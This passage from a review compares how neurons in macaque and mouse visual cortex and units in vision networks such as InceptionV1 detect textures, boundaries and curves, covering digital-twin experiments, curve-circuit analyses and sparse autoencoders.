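Cadena and colleagues tested whether deeper networks would predict macaque V1 better. They showed two awake monkeys 1,450 greyscale photographs and four synthetic textures based on each photograph, for 60 milliseconds per image. They then compared several models on held-out images.

A linear-nonlinear model explained about 16% of the explainable variance in V1 neurons' responses. A bank of Gabor filters that included energy-model units, which model complex cells, explained about 45%. A three-layer convolutional network trained only on the recorded responses reached about 50%. VGG-19 did best, at about 52%. The researchers left its weights unchanged and predicted each neuron's response from a weighted sum of one layer's outputs. Yamins (2025), in *Deep CNNs and the Ventral Visual Stream*, gives similar figures for V1: 50% for a network, 39% for a set of wavelets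 (another kind of localised striped filter) and 17% for a linear-nonlinear model.

The largest improvement came from adding complex cells to the model, not from deep learning. The networks scored five to seven percentage points higher than the Gabor filter bank. That gain is evidence that V1 neurons are selective for features that Gabor filters miss, but even the best model left about half of the repeatable variation unexplained.

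Among VGG-19's layers, conv3_1, the fifth convolutional layer, predicted V1 best. This fits poorly with the common shorthand that a network's first layer corresponds to V1. A first-layer unit applies one filter and a ReLU, which is almost the linear-nonlinear model, the worst of those tested. It also lacks the second stage needed to model complex cells.

But V1 is not necessarily five steps deep. VGG-19's filters are only 3 pixels wide, so it needs several layers to cover an area that InceptionV1's first filters cover at once. A layer can also do well partly because its receptive fields happen to match the neurons' in size. The network trained directly on the recordings was almost as good with three layers. V1 also doesn't receive raw pixels. Yamins notes that a three-layer network best fits the responses of retinal ganglion cells to natural images, and those cells come two stages before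 V1. It seems safer to say that the first layer contains filters that resemble simple cells' receptive fields than that the whole layer resembles V1.

Later models do better in mice. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* reports that small networks explain over 70% of the explainable variance in mouse V1. If models explained 50% of the response variance in macaque V1 instead of 35%, Olshausen and Field's calculation would raise the share of V1 understood from 14% to 20%.

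### Corners, curves and textures

If Gabor filters are not enough to describe V1, some of its neurons presumably prefer other patterns. Tang, Lee and colleagues looked for such neurons in *Complex Pattern Selectivity in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* (2018). They used two-photon imaging, a form of fluorescence microscopy, in the upper layers of V1 in awake macaques. Their stimuli included large numbers of corners, junctions and curves as well as bars and edges. A large proportion of the neurons responded more strongly to one of these complex patterns than to the lines or edges that made it up.

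An ordinary simple cell can respond to a corner because one arm of the corner lies at the cell's preferred angle, but corner-selective cells respond more to the whole corner than to either arm alone. *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* tests the same idea by comparing how well network models predict responses in macaque V1. The first stage of each model contains either Gabor filters or a more varied set of shapes from sparse coding. The models with varied shapes predicted responses better, especially for neurons that earlier tests had classed as selective for complex patterns. These results suggest that some curvature tuning, which is better known from areas after V1, starts in V1.

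Imaging experiments still depend on someone choosing which corners and curves to show. Walker, Sinz and their colleagues avoided that choice in the mouse by using a model to synthesize the image that would most excite each neuron. Many of these images looked nothing like Gabor filters and contained sharp corners, checkerboards, curved strokes and irregular textures made of dots. Most of the real neurons responded more strongly to their synthesized image than to the best Gabor filter, so the departures from the Gabor shape were not just artifacts of the model.

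These images do not show which changes a neuron would tolerate. If a neuron's image contains a patch of dots, the neuron may respond only to dots in those positions, or it may respond to any similar texture.

### High-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1

In his part of the 2005 review, Olshausen complained that nobody had managed to find even an object's simple outline with filters like those of simple and complex cells. Brightness edges also occur inside objects, as on a striped shirt, and may be nearly absent from the outline, as with a grey cat on a grey carpet. Other cues are therefore needed, and InceptionV1 uses several, including a change in how fine the texture is.

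In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) identified 15 units in mixed3a that respond when one side of their receptive field contains a fine pattern (high spatial frequency) and the other a coarse or smooth one (low spatial frequency). The photographs that excite one of these units usually show a sharp, textured object in front of a blurred background, such as the mesh of a microphone or the head feathers of a hummingbird. The unit detects a change of frequency, which often marks an object's boundary, but it also responds to the text of a watermark, where no object ends.

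To check this, Schubert and colleagues made artificial images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, then varied the angle of the border and the ratio of the patterns' frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of angles, and together the 15 units covered the full circle. The researchers also synthesized several images at once for a unit, with a term that rewarded differences between them. The resulting images differed in detail but kept the contrast between fine and coarse patterns.

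The weights show that the network builds these units mostly from inputs without much preference for angle, which is simpler than the alternative of lining up smaller detectors of texture contrast that already have an orientation. The strongest inputs from conv2d2 form two groups, one responding to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones. All the detectors use the same two groups, but differ in where the weights are positive and where they are negative.

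Schubert and colleagues made this precise with non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of weights with a few simple components. Here it amounts to

w(c, i, j) ≈ H(c) · s(i, j) + L(c) · t(i, j),

where w is the weight from channel c at position (i, j). H is a fixed mixture of channels that respond to high frequencies, L is a fixed mixture that responds to low ones, and the maps s and t give each mixture's weight at each position. The two maps come out almost exactly opposite, so t ≈ −s. If h and l are the outputs of the two mixtures, the unit's response is roughly

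max(0, b + Σ s(i, j) · [h(i, j) − l(i, j)]).

This is the same calculation as an edge detector's, with the fineness of the pattern in place of brightness. A simplified detector has two positions, with a weight of +1 on the left and −1 on the right, and no constant. A fine texture gives h − l = 1 and a smooth one gives −1. With the fine texture on the left and the smooth one on the right, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2. If the same texture covers both sides, the sum is 0. With the smooth texture on the left and the fine one on the right, the sum is −2, which ReLU turns into 0.

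Tests with artificial patches of a single frequency confirmed that the mixtures' outputs depend strongly on frequency and very little on angle. The two components may have been so clear because InceptionV1 passes conv2d2's output through a small number of channels before mixed3a, which already forces the weights into a few shared mixtures. However, similar components appeared in networks without this bottleneck. Schubert and colleagues found high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet, each about 30% of the way through the network.

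The next layer, mixed3b, contains units that detect object boundaries, and these are the main recipients of input from the high-low frequency detectors. Of the 20 mixed3b units with the strongest combined weights from the detectors, eight take part in some kind of boundary detection. Unit 345, for example, responds to vertical boundaries. It has positive weights along a vertical line from detectors of both polarities, so it responds whichever side has the higher-frequency pattern. Complex Gabor units become invariant to polarity in the same way. Unit 345 also takes input from edge detectors, colour-contrast detectors and units that respond to the ends of lines, so it can detect a boundary even if one of these cues is missing.

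Some mixed3b units have negative weights from the high-low frequency detectors. A strong change of frequency then lowers the unit's activation, which helps when part of an object should continue without a break. Schubert and colleagues inferred all these roles from the weights. A stronger test would be to delete the detectors and measure how much worse the boundary units perform.

### Two-part receptive fields in mouse V1

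In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026), Zhiwei Ding, Dat Tran and colleagues investigated which changes to an image leave a neuron's response largely unchanged. They built digital twins as Walker and Sinz's group had, this time from the responses of neurons in the upper layers of V1 to 5,100 photographs, each shown for half a second. Across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.71 after correction for noise, or roughly 50% of the explainable variance.

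For each selected neuron, the researchers first synthesized the most exciting input. From that image they made 20 others, as different from one another as possible pixel by pixel, while keeping the digital twin's response at 85% or more of its maximum. They called these images varied exciting inputs. The neuron seems to need the features that all 20 images share, and it tolerates variation in the rest.

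The method gave the right answers for simulated cells whose properties were known. For a simulated simple cell, it produced 20 nearly identical Gabor patterns. For a simulated complex cell, it produced Gabor patterns with the same orientation and different phases. Some of the mouse neurons resembled one or the other. Others preferred a texture and responded to almost any piece cut from it. But for many neurons, the images had two distinct parts. One part had the same pattern in all 20 images, while the other looked like a different piece of the same texture in each image. Ding and colleagues call these neurons bipartite.

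Ding and colleagues had so far found the two-part structure only in the digital twin, so they built images to test it in the mice. They copied the fixed part from the most exciting input and filled the other part with random cuts from a synthesized texture. For comparison, they made images entirely from cuts of a single texture, which should also excite the neuron if its whole receptive field tolerates shifts. They showed the mice both sets along with the original varied inputs.

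| Images shown to the mice | Average response of the real neurons |
|---|---|
| Varied exciting inputs | 75% of the response to the most exciting input |
| Most exciting input with random changes | 55% of the response to the varied inputs |
| Photographs similar to the most exciting input | 63% of the response to the varied inputs |
| Pieces of a single texture | 31% of the response to the varied inputs |
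| Two-part images | 86% of the response to the varied inputs |

The randomly changed images and the photographs were closer to the most exciting input, pixel by pixel, than the varied inputs were, but they excited the neurons less. The neurons' tolerance therefore depends on which changes are made, not just on how small they are. The real neurons were a little less tolerant than their twins, with 75% against a predicted minimum of 85%. Still, the large gap between 86% and 31% is the best evidence that these neurons respond differently to the two parts of their receptive fields.

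Both parts contributed to the response. Blanking out the fixed part of the most exciting input reduced the response to 74%, and blanking out the textured part reduced it to 33%. Replacing the fixed part of a two-part image with bits of random photographs lowered the response to 55%, and using another neuron's texture lowered it to 74%.

For most of these tests, Ding and colleagues picked neurons whose varied inputs differed a lot. They repeated the experiment with neurons chosen at random from the roughly 79% that were reliable and well predicted, and found the same pattern. Despite the mice's poor eyesight, their V1 activity differed between the varied inputs. A classifier reading the activity of the recorded neurons could tell which of two such images was on the screen 80% of the time, against 50% by chance.

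### Do the mouse neurons detect boundaries?

In 76.5% of the neurons, the textured part of the receptive field preferred finer patterns than the fixed part. Ding and colleagues wondered whether the neurons were detecting boundaries between objects and their backgrounds, where the texture often changes. They tested this only in the digital twin, using more than a million crops from photographs of birds whose outlines people had marked. For each model neuron, they picked the 100 crops that excited it most. The division between the two parts of the receptive field lined up with the bird's outline better in these crops than in random ones for 51.4% of the neurons, and worse for 4.9%.

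They then kept the outlines but filled the bird and the background with gratings. For 99.1% of the model V1 neurons, the image that produced the strongest response contained a boundary, while for most simulated simple and complex cells it was a single uninterrupted grating. Of the V1 neurons, 39.2% preferred a boundary where only the spatial frequency changed, 21.6% one where only the orientation changed, and 38.3% one where both did. The textured part of the receptive field lined up with the side that had the finer grating, whether that was the bird or the background. So the model neurons seem to detect a difference in pattern, and the result doesn't require them to identify which side is the object.

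In a press release from the University of Göttingen, Andreas Tolias, one of the senior researchers, called these "precisely the kinds of signals needed to separate an object from its background". That is plausible, but a signal can be useful for a task without the animal using it. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had shown the bird outlines to the mice and recorded the neurons' responses, or silenced the neurons and tested whether the mice still found objects.

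*Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation* reports that mice could not separate a figure from its background when they had to do so regardless of texture. Recordings from three visual areas, including V1, also showed no signal for the figure that was independent of texture. Ding and colleagues cite other experiments in which mice did use texture to find objects. These findings are compatible if mice can learn to use particular texture differences but do not generalise from them. In that case, two-part neurons would give the mouse a cue for boundaries but not a general boundary detector.

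### The wiring behind the invariance

Ding and colleagues used the MICrONS dataset to test whether a neuron that tolerates more variation gets its input from neurons that tolerate less, as in Hubel and Wiesel's scheme. The connections come from electron microscopy of the tissue, but each neuron's tolerance was estimated with a model. Because the MICrONS mouse had mostly seen movies, they used an existing digital twin to predict its responses to photographs, then trained a second model on those predictions. They checked this procedure in three other mice, where images made with the second model drove the real neurons nearly as well as predicted.

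The study analysed 19 sending neurons and 570 receiving neurons, which formed 706 connected pairs. It compared these with 18,162 pairs in which the sending neuron's axon ran close to the other neuron's dendrites without making a synapse. This comparison helps separate the effect of connection from that of proximity, since nearby neurons may be similar anyway. The study measured tolerance as the diversity of the varied inputs, scaled so that an ideal simple cell scores 0 and an ideal complex cell scores 1.

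The receiving neuron scored 0.16 higher for tolerance on average in connected pairs, and 0.14 higher in unconnected pairs. The gap of 0.02 is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Since most of the difference is present even without a synapse, the 19 sending neurons were evidently less tolerant than their neighbourhood in general. Less tolerant sending neurons also tended to make more synapses for a given length of contact, with a correlation of −0.49 across the 19 neurons. Ding and colleagues describe these results as the first evidence for such a hierarchy between individual neurons within one cortical layer, but the effect is small and rests on few sending neurons.

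The analysis also showed that connected neurons had more similar preferred images than unconnected ones. It does not show how a two-part receptive field arises. That would require knowing the combined inputs of a two-part neuron, most of which are still missing from the reconstruction.

### How close the parallel is

In 2021, Schubert and colleagues had no neurons to compare with their high-low frequency detectors, but they wrote that frequency detection "might well be commonplace in both natural and artificial vision systems" and noted that photographers value the blur of an out-of-focus background. Five years later, Ding and colleagues wrote that the two-part neurons closely parallel these detectors. They suggested that both natural and artificial vision systems may use this kind of receptive field to detect boundaries.

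The two kinds of unit resemble each other in having two adjacent regions, one of which prefers finer patterns than the other. Neither simple cells nor complex cells have this arrangement. Nobody built the resemblance into InceptionV1.

The regions themselves work differently in the network and the mouse, though, so the network units are not exact equivalents of the mouse neurons. A high-low frequency detector takes its input from general detectors of fine and coarse patterns, so it is flexible about the details on both sides. In a two-part neuron, only one side is flexible, and the other needs a particular pattern. When Ding and colleagues tried a version of their description in which both sides could vary, as in the network, the resulting images resembled the varied inputs less and were less effective.

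The comparison is also much better supported on the network's side. Researchers know which channels feed a high-low frequency detector and which boundary units it feeds. For the mouse neurons, they have a description and a good test of it in the animal, but the evidence that the neurons prefer boundaries comes only from the twin. The twin is a convolutional network trained on responses to ImageNet photographs, so it might share some biases with networks like InceptionV1. The recorded responses to the two-part images make it unlikely that the receptive fields are such an artefact, but no recordings yet provide similar evidence for the boundary preference.

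Even a perfect match would not show that the two systems have the same goal. InceptionV1 learned from labels to name the objects in photographs, while a mouse has to find food and avoid owls without labels and with much blurrier vision. Texture often changes at the edges of objects, so detecting these changes could help with either goal. Whether macaque V1 contains two-part neurons is a separate question. Ding and colleagues expect some similarities but also important differences. Mice fail at texture-independent segmentation, which suggests that the differences may matter most for these neurons.

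## Curve detectors in convolutional networks

Layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 contains ten curve detectors, along with boundary units that take input from the high-low frequency detectors. Each curve detector responds most to an arc in one orientation, such as one that bulges upwards. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, calls curve detectors probably the best characterised units in the network.

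Most of that work dates from 2020 and 2021, when a group at OpenAI that included Chris Olah spent months on these ten units, although they had expected to need a week. Nearly all researchers accept that networks contain edge detectors, but many doubt that units which seem to detect ears or faces really do so. The group chose curve detectors because of this disagreement, since they are a small step beyond edge detectors. They are also practical to study, because curves are easy to draw and the units are close enough to the input that researchers can trace every connection back to the pixels. InceptionV1's training does not directly reward it for detecting curves, since the labels only name objects.

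### From conv2d2 to mixed4a

The first curve units appear in conv2d2, the third layer, and come in two types. Concentric-curve units respond to several nested arcs with the same orientation. Combed-edge units respond to curves and also to a line with shorter lines sticking out of it at right angles. These units also respond weakly to curves in the opposite orientation, which the OpenAI group called an echo. For example, a unit that responds most to an arch responds a little to the same arc turned upside down.

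Some units in mixed3a respond to a single arc instead of a nested set, but they still have echoes. The ten units in mixed3b each respond to one continuous range of orientations, without echoes. Olah and colleagues put the radius of the arcs that drive these ten units at around 60 pixels. Mixed3b also has "double curve" units, which respond to arcs in two very different orientations.

The next layer, mixed4a, uses the curve units to build detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. Its own curve units are harder to classify. Unit 406 responds to upward-facing curves but also to curves at two other angles. It makes more sense as a detector of tilted circles, because the photographs that excite it show the tops of cups and pans at a slant. The OpenAI group conceded that whether to call such a unit a shape detector or an object detector is a matter of judgement.

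### Four claims about one unit

Saying that a unit "detects curves" can mean more than that it responds to pictures of curves, which is fairly easy to show. The OpenAI group separated four claims and tested them mainly on unit 379 of mixed3b, usually written 3b:379.

| Claim | Meaning | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | The curve drives the unit, not something that often accompanies curves | Feature visualization and attribution |
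| Generality | The unit responds to curves of many radii, colours and textures | Drawn curves |
| Purity | The unit has no important second function | Varied feature visualizations and hand-labelled photographs |
| Family | Together, the units cover every orientation | Joint tuning curves |

Feature visualization for the curve units always produced images of curves. This is evidence that curves cause the units to respond, because the procedure adds only what raises the response. The group also synthesized sets of deliberately varied images, and still got only curves. If a unit responded equally strongly to two things, such as cat faces and car fronts, these images would probably have included both.

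The synthesized images also show small lines sticking out from the curve at right angles, like the teeth of a comb, and these lines excite the units slightly. The same effect appears in curve detectors from other networks, including ones trained to recognise places instead of objects. Nobody knows why the units respond to these lines. The lines may often accompany real curves, as spokes do in wheels and marks do around the rim of a clock. The response could also be a side effect of how the network assembles its line detectors.

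Synthesized images show only what activates a unit most strongly, so the group also looked at ordinary photographs. Unit 379 fires in 11% of cases. In the rest, its weighted sum is negative, often strongly. The average over all cases is about −200. The strongest responses come from curves like the one in the unit's feature visualization, and weak responses come from curves that are too flat or slightly rotated. Sums near zero mostly come from straight lines or images without arcs, and the most negative sums come from curves rotated by more than 45 degrees.

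Many of the photographs that excite the unit most show clocks, so the researchers used attribution to test whether it detects clocks. A mixed3b unit sums the outputs of mixed3a units, each multiplied by a weight, so each product is exactly what that input contributed to the sum. The researchers then synthesized a picture of the inputs that had contributed most. For photographs of clocks, the picture showed the curve of the rim.

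### The hand-labelled photographs

To test the unit's purity, one of the researchers sorted over 800 photographs by eye without seeing how strongly the unit had responded to them. He sampled a fixed number from each band of activation and labeled each photograph "curve", "imperfect curve", "unrelated", or "opposing curve". Nearly all the photographs with high activations contained curves.

But high activations are rare, and across the whole dataset, most of the photographs he would label as curves would excite the unit weakly or not at all. The group attributed this partly to labelling errors and partly to how common weak responses are. They did not publish a figure for the share of all curves that the unit detects, because errors among the many weak cases would have dominated it.

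They instead asked how much each type of image contributes to the unit's average output, which is

Σ a · p(a),

where p(a) is the share of cases with activation a. Suppose that, of 1,000 images, 890 give an output of 0, 100 give 1 and 10 give 15. The total is 100 + 150 = 250. The ten strongest images are only 1% of the set but supply 60% of the output that later layers receive. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of unit 379's average output.

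The other 45% comes from images in which the researcher saw no suitable curve. The group argued that many of these images contain faint curves he had missed, because attribution pictures revealed them. After looking at hundreds of curves, he had also begun to see afterimages, so he could not always tell whether a faint curve was there. The attribution pictures are weaker evidence here than in the clock test, because they show whichever mixed3a units contributed. Many of those units are themselves curve detectors, so the picture is likely to contain a curve even if the photograph does not. The 55% figure therefore supports the claim that detecting curves is the unit's main function, but it does not rule out a minor second one. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues concluded only that any other stimuli must be rare or cause weaker responses.

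### Rotated photographs, drawn curves and angles

To measure the joint tuning curves, the group took photographs that excited one curve unit, rotated them, and recorded the responses of all ten units. Each unit's response formed a bell shape around its preferred orientation, and as one unit's response fell, the next one's rose. This is good evidence that the units detect rotated versions of the same thing. It is weaker evidence that they form a family, because their coverage of orientations is uneven. The preferred orientations in mixed3b have two large gaps and some smaller ones between them, which the double-curve units only partly fill.

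Photographs don't come with measurements of their curves, so the researchers also drew arcs with known orientation and curvature. The results support the view that the units detect curves in general. Simple drawings raised the units' activations up to 24 standard deviations above their average for photographs, and changing the colour or brightness, or filling in the shape, made little difference. The units also responded to arcs with a wide range of radii. They responded somewhat to straight edges in a narrow band of orientations, which makes sense if a straight edge is treated as a curve of infinite radius. They responded to tightly curved arcs over a wider range of orientations than to flatter ones, because a tight arc includes more directions.

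The units prefer curves to corners, although their tolerance for radius suggested that they might respond to any shape with suitably oriented parts. The researchers tested this with corners made of two straight arms. A unit responded somewhat when one arm was tangent to its preferred curve, and more when both were. When the researchers gradually rounded the corners into arcs, the response increased at each step. The weaker responses to corners are what one would expect from a detector that adds up evidence along a curve.

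In the same drawings, changes in orientation or curvature that a person can barely see sometimes changed the response by several standard deviations. The group called the units fragile, and saw the same problem as early as the Gabor units of conv2d1. They had varied only orientation and curvature, so they expected worse cases among the many other ways to change an image. The description "a curve in this orientation" therefore gives only the broad pattern of the units' responses, since two nearly identical curves that both fit it can produce very different responses.

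### How the network assembles a curve

After studying what the curve units respond to, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) examined how the network builds them in *Curve Circuits*. They traced the connections back through five layers to the input. Gabor filters combine into rough line detectors, which combine into better line detectors and small curve detectors. These in turn combine into the curve units of mixed3b.

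At each step, the weights from a line detector are positive where its line would be a tangent to the curve, and inputs with opposing orientations have negative weights. A tangent is a straight line that touches a curve at one point and runs in the same direction there.

A simplified arch detector shows how this works. It takes input from three positions in a row, and at each position there are detectors for horizontal, vertical, rising (/) and falling (\\) lines. Each detector outputs 1 for a line at its own angle and 0.5 for one halfway to the next angle. An arch rises on the left, is level in the middle and falls on the right, so the weights are:

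| Position | Weight of +1 | Weight of −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Rising | Falling |
| Middle | Horizontal | Vertical |
| Right | Falling | Rising |

All other weights are zero. The unit adds up its inputs, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU.

| Stimulus | Left | Middle | Right | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Shallow arch | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Corner pointing up | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
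| Horizontal line | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rising line | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cup | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Texture with lines at every angle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unit responds less strongly to the corner than to the arch, as in the experiments with drawn corners. Without the negative weights, the texture's sum would be 3, the same as the arch's, and the unit would respond to any sufficiently busy pattern.

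In the real network, small curve detectors from mixed3a are major inputs to the mixed3b units. Olah and colleagues examined the 5-by-5 grid of weights from one mixed3a curve unit to a mixed3b unit with the same orientation. The positive weights form an arc, surrounded by weights that are zero or slightly negative. When the two units' orientations differ slightly, the weights are often stronger on the side of the arc that the mixed3a unit matches better. When the units have opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative.

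These negative weights would explain why the echoes disappear in mixed3b. Suppose an arch unit in mixed3a outputs 3 for an arch and 0.5 for a cup, and a cup unit does the reverse. A mixed3b unit that subtracts the cup unit's output from the arch unit's gets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 for an arch. For a cup it gets 0.5 − 3 = −2.5, which ReLU sets to 0.

Researchers don't have to work this out separately for each of the ten units, because the weights rotate along with the preferred orientation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe this kind of symmetry as equivariance. A function f is equivariant if

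f(g · x) = g · f(x),

where x is an image and g a transformation, here a rotation. If f gives the responses of ten evenly spaced curve units, rotating the image by 36 degrees passes each unit's response on to its neighbour. The weights have a matching symmetry. If T rotates a unit's preferred orientation, the weight from a to b is about the same as the weight from T(a) to T(b). The symmetry is only approximate in InceptionV1, where the units are not evenly spaced, but it greatly reduces how much there is to explain.

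The explanation covers only the largest weights. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second cause of firing in the circuit, but they acknowledged that they did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

### The hand-written replacement

To test their account, Cammarata's group wrote a small Python program that set the weights of an empty network based on their understanding of the circuit, without copying them from InceptionV1. The resulting network needed no training and had hundreds of units over five layers, with around 50,000 weights.

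Cammarata and colleagues then showed the same drawn curves to both networks. They report that the hand-written curve units approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. The natural units tolerate differences in colour and texture, but the hand-written ones were much less robust to them.

*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024), a philosophical account of how to explain neural networks, treats the work on curve detectors as a model case. The researchers took a mechanism apart, assigned a function to each part, and put it back together. Rabiza concludes that the close resemblance between the rebuilt circuit and the original confirms the researchers' account of how the circuit is organised.

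The replacement shows that the proposed method is enough to detect drawn curves in roughly the way InceptionV1 does. This is a demanding test of an explanation, because the researchers could not have chosen the weights from a vague account of the circuit. But two different circuits can behave alike, so the resemblance alone does not show that InceptionV1 uses this method. The evidence for that comes from its trained weights. The replacement's trouble with colour and texture also suggests that a good part of the work of InceptionV1's circuit is handling the variety of real photographs, work that the simple account leaves out.

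### How a sparse autoencoder works

The work of 2020 and 2021 tried to explain networks by studying single units. This approach will miss any features that a network stores as directions across several units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network designed to find such directions. It is trained on the activity of one layer of a larger network, and it represents that activity as a sum of a few patterns from a long list.

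Let x be the list of outputs from a layer's units at one position in the image. The autoencoder first computes a strength for each feature:

fᵢ = max(0, Σ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ + cᵢ).

It then uses these strengths to rebuild the original activity:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ.

Each dᵢ is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activity across the units, and b is a constant pattern. Training adjusts W, c, b and the directions to minimise

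Loss = Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖.

The loss is very close to the one Olshausen and Field used for image patches in 1996, with a reconstruction error and a penalty on active features, weighted by λ. The penalty also includes the length of each direction, ‖dᵢ‖, which replaces their limit on the size of the patterns. The main differences are that the input is a network's activity instead of pixels, and that a single formula computes the strengths without a separate search for every input.

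The autoencoder can find a feature that no single unit represents. For example, if one unit prefers arcs at 0 degrees and another at 40 degrees, an arc at 20 degrees might give an output of 0.7 in both. With one direction for each unit, the autoencoder needs two strengths of 0.7, and the penalty is 1.4λ. A third direction of length 1 that points equally towards both units needs only one strength, of 0.99, so the penalty is 0.99λ. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so training favours giving arcs at 20 degrees their own direction if they are common enough.

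### The missing curve detectors

Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers of InceptionV1, using activity from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph and about five billion training samples in all. Most positions show backgrounds that barely activate the units, so Gorton sampled strongly active positions more often. For mixed3a and mixed3b, each autoencoder had eight features for every unit in the part of the layer it was trained on.

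Gorton then tested the mixed3b features with drawn curves, as the OpenAI group had tested the units. Some features closely matched the known curve units. Others responded to curves at orientations in the gaps between those the known units covered. The network therefore represented these orientations too, but in combinations of units, so a search through single units could not find them.

The double-curve unit 359 was also a mixture. It contributed mainly to three features, one for each of its two curve orientations and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a larger λ. As λ increased, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the two single-curve features rose. This is expected if the unit carries two separate curve features in superposition, but it also shows that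 the features an autoencoder finds depend partly on its settings.

Other units had been more misleading. Researchers had been unable to classify unit 44 of conv2d1, only two layers from the input. Gorton's autoencoder divided the unit's activity among features for brightness gradients in various directions, colour contrast and complex Gabors. It also split a boundary unit in mixed3b that prefers fur on one side into a general boundary feature and one specific to fur.

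Gorton called the study a very early report and presented examples, not a systematic survey. From mixed3a onwards, InceptionV1 runs filters of several sizes side by side in separate branches, and the main experiments covered only the 3×3 branch in mixed3a and the 5×5 branch in mixed3b. In later experiments on all of mixed3b, even the feature most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weights there. Curve features were among the most concentrated, so leaving out the other branches probably matters less for them than for other features.

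These results correct the account of the curve circuit but don't refute it. The ten units do detect curves, and the weights between them have the structure that Cammarata and colleagues described. But they are not the only curve detectors, and a circuit diagram drawn only in terms of units leaves some out. Polysemantic units that look like exceptions to the diagram can be part of the circuit.

### Separate detectors or one continuous code

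If combinations of units can fill the gaps, it is not clear how many curve detectors there are. In the example with arcs at 0, 20 and 40 degrees, a larger autoencoder dictionary could add a direction for arcs at 10 degrees. In *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Nick Cammarata, argue that both the units and Gorton's features are slices of one continuous structure, and that the large number of separate curve features is an artefact of the autoencoder.

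Their alternative groups the directions into blocks. An ordinary sparse autoencoder limits how many directions are active, while theirs limits how many blocks are active and lets the directions within an active block vary freely. The simplest case has two directions at right angles. A curve of strength r and orientation θ then has the coordinates

(r cos θ, r sin θ).

The length of this pair, r, gives the strength of the curve, and the angle gives its orientation, so each orientation doesn't need a separate direction. The energy model of a complex cell uses the same pair of functions for the phase of an edge, but keeps only the strength.

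Fel and colleagues tested the method on artificial data made by adding up known circles, spheres and other shapes. Their three versions recovered 93 to 97% of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. They then trained it on activity from InceptionV1, and a single block responded to drawn curves in every orientation.

They had allowed the block 16 dimensions, far more than a circle needs. To see how it used them, they split its response into components that repeat once, twice or three times as the curve turns through 360 degrees. These accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The first component distinguishes an arch from a cup, while the second is the same for both because it repeats every 180 degrees. They think units that respond equally to opposite orientations use this second component.

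The result makes it harder to treat the number of curve features in a dictionary as a fact about the network. It is weaker evidence that the block, rather than the units, is the real part of the network. Ten units with bell-shaped tuning and preferred orientations spaced around a circle also trace a closed loop of activity as a curve in the image rotates, so both descriptions can fit the same activity. The units are also not an arbitrary way to divide the loop, because the network applies ReLU to each one separately and their weights rotate with their preferred orientations. The continuous description is simpler for questions about what the layer as a whole represents, but the hand-written circuit needed units and the weights between them, and nobody has yet rebuilt it from blocks.

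### Curve detectors in other networks

In 2020 the OpenAI group wrote that curve detectors appeared in every vision network they had examined in detail. *Zoom In* shows examples from AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG-19 and a version of ResNet. The group also found some of the same low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs. But Olah and colleagues described this evidence as anecdotal. They said that researchers could show the features really match only by characterising them carefully in many networks and then checking that the weights connecting them have the same structure.

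Olah and colleagues reported a less direct test in their article on equivariance. They trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1 in which half the units had to come in 16 rotated copies, but the design did not determine what those units would detect. Because nobody had tuned the network, it classified images very badly, but its version of mixed3b still contained curve detectors, along with familiar boundary and fur detectors.

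All these networks use convolution, so the curve detectors might be a product of that design. Vision transformers provide a better test because they cut the image into square patches and combine information across them through a step called attention.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that some features in the second layer of one vision transformer respond to curves. Each has a preferred angle, and together they cover the full circle. The researchers found these features by training sparse autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers. The autoencoders keep a fixed number of the strongest features and set the others to zero, rather than penalising activity. In blind ratings of samples, the researchers and 16 non-specialists found the autoencoder features easier to interpret than the transformers' units at every depth.

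This is the strongest evidence so far that curve detectors do not depend on convolution. The detectors are directions across several units, so a search through single units might have missed them. The evidence rests mainly on tuning curves, which show that a detector prefers one orientation but not whether it tolerates changes in radius and colour, which the OpenAI group tested in InceptionV1.

Some early features in the transformer also depend on where the patch boundaries fall. A detector for L-shaped corners responded when a corner was well aligned with the patch grid, but not when the same corner was split between patches. A convolutional layer applies the same filters at closely spaced positions across the image, so a small shift would not split a corner.

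## Curves, corners and textures in V2 and V4

Some neurons in macaque V1 prefer curves and corners to straight lines, but no family of cortical neurons is as well documented as the network's ten curve detectors in mixed3b. The best candidates for a cortical counterpart are in V4. Their responses to a curve also depend on which side of an object the curve is on, which seems to have little effect on the network's detectors. V2 lies between V1 and V4, and its neurons have been harder to describe than those in either area.

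### End-stopped cells

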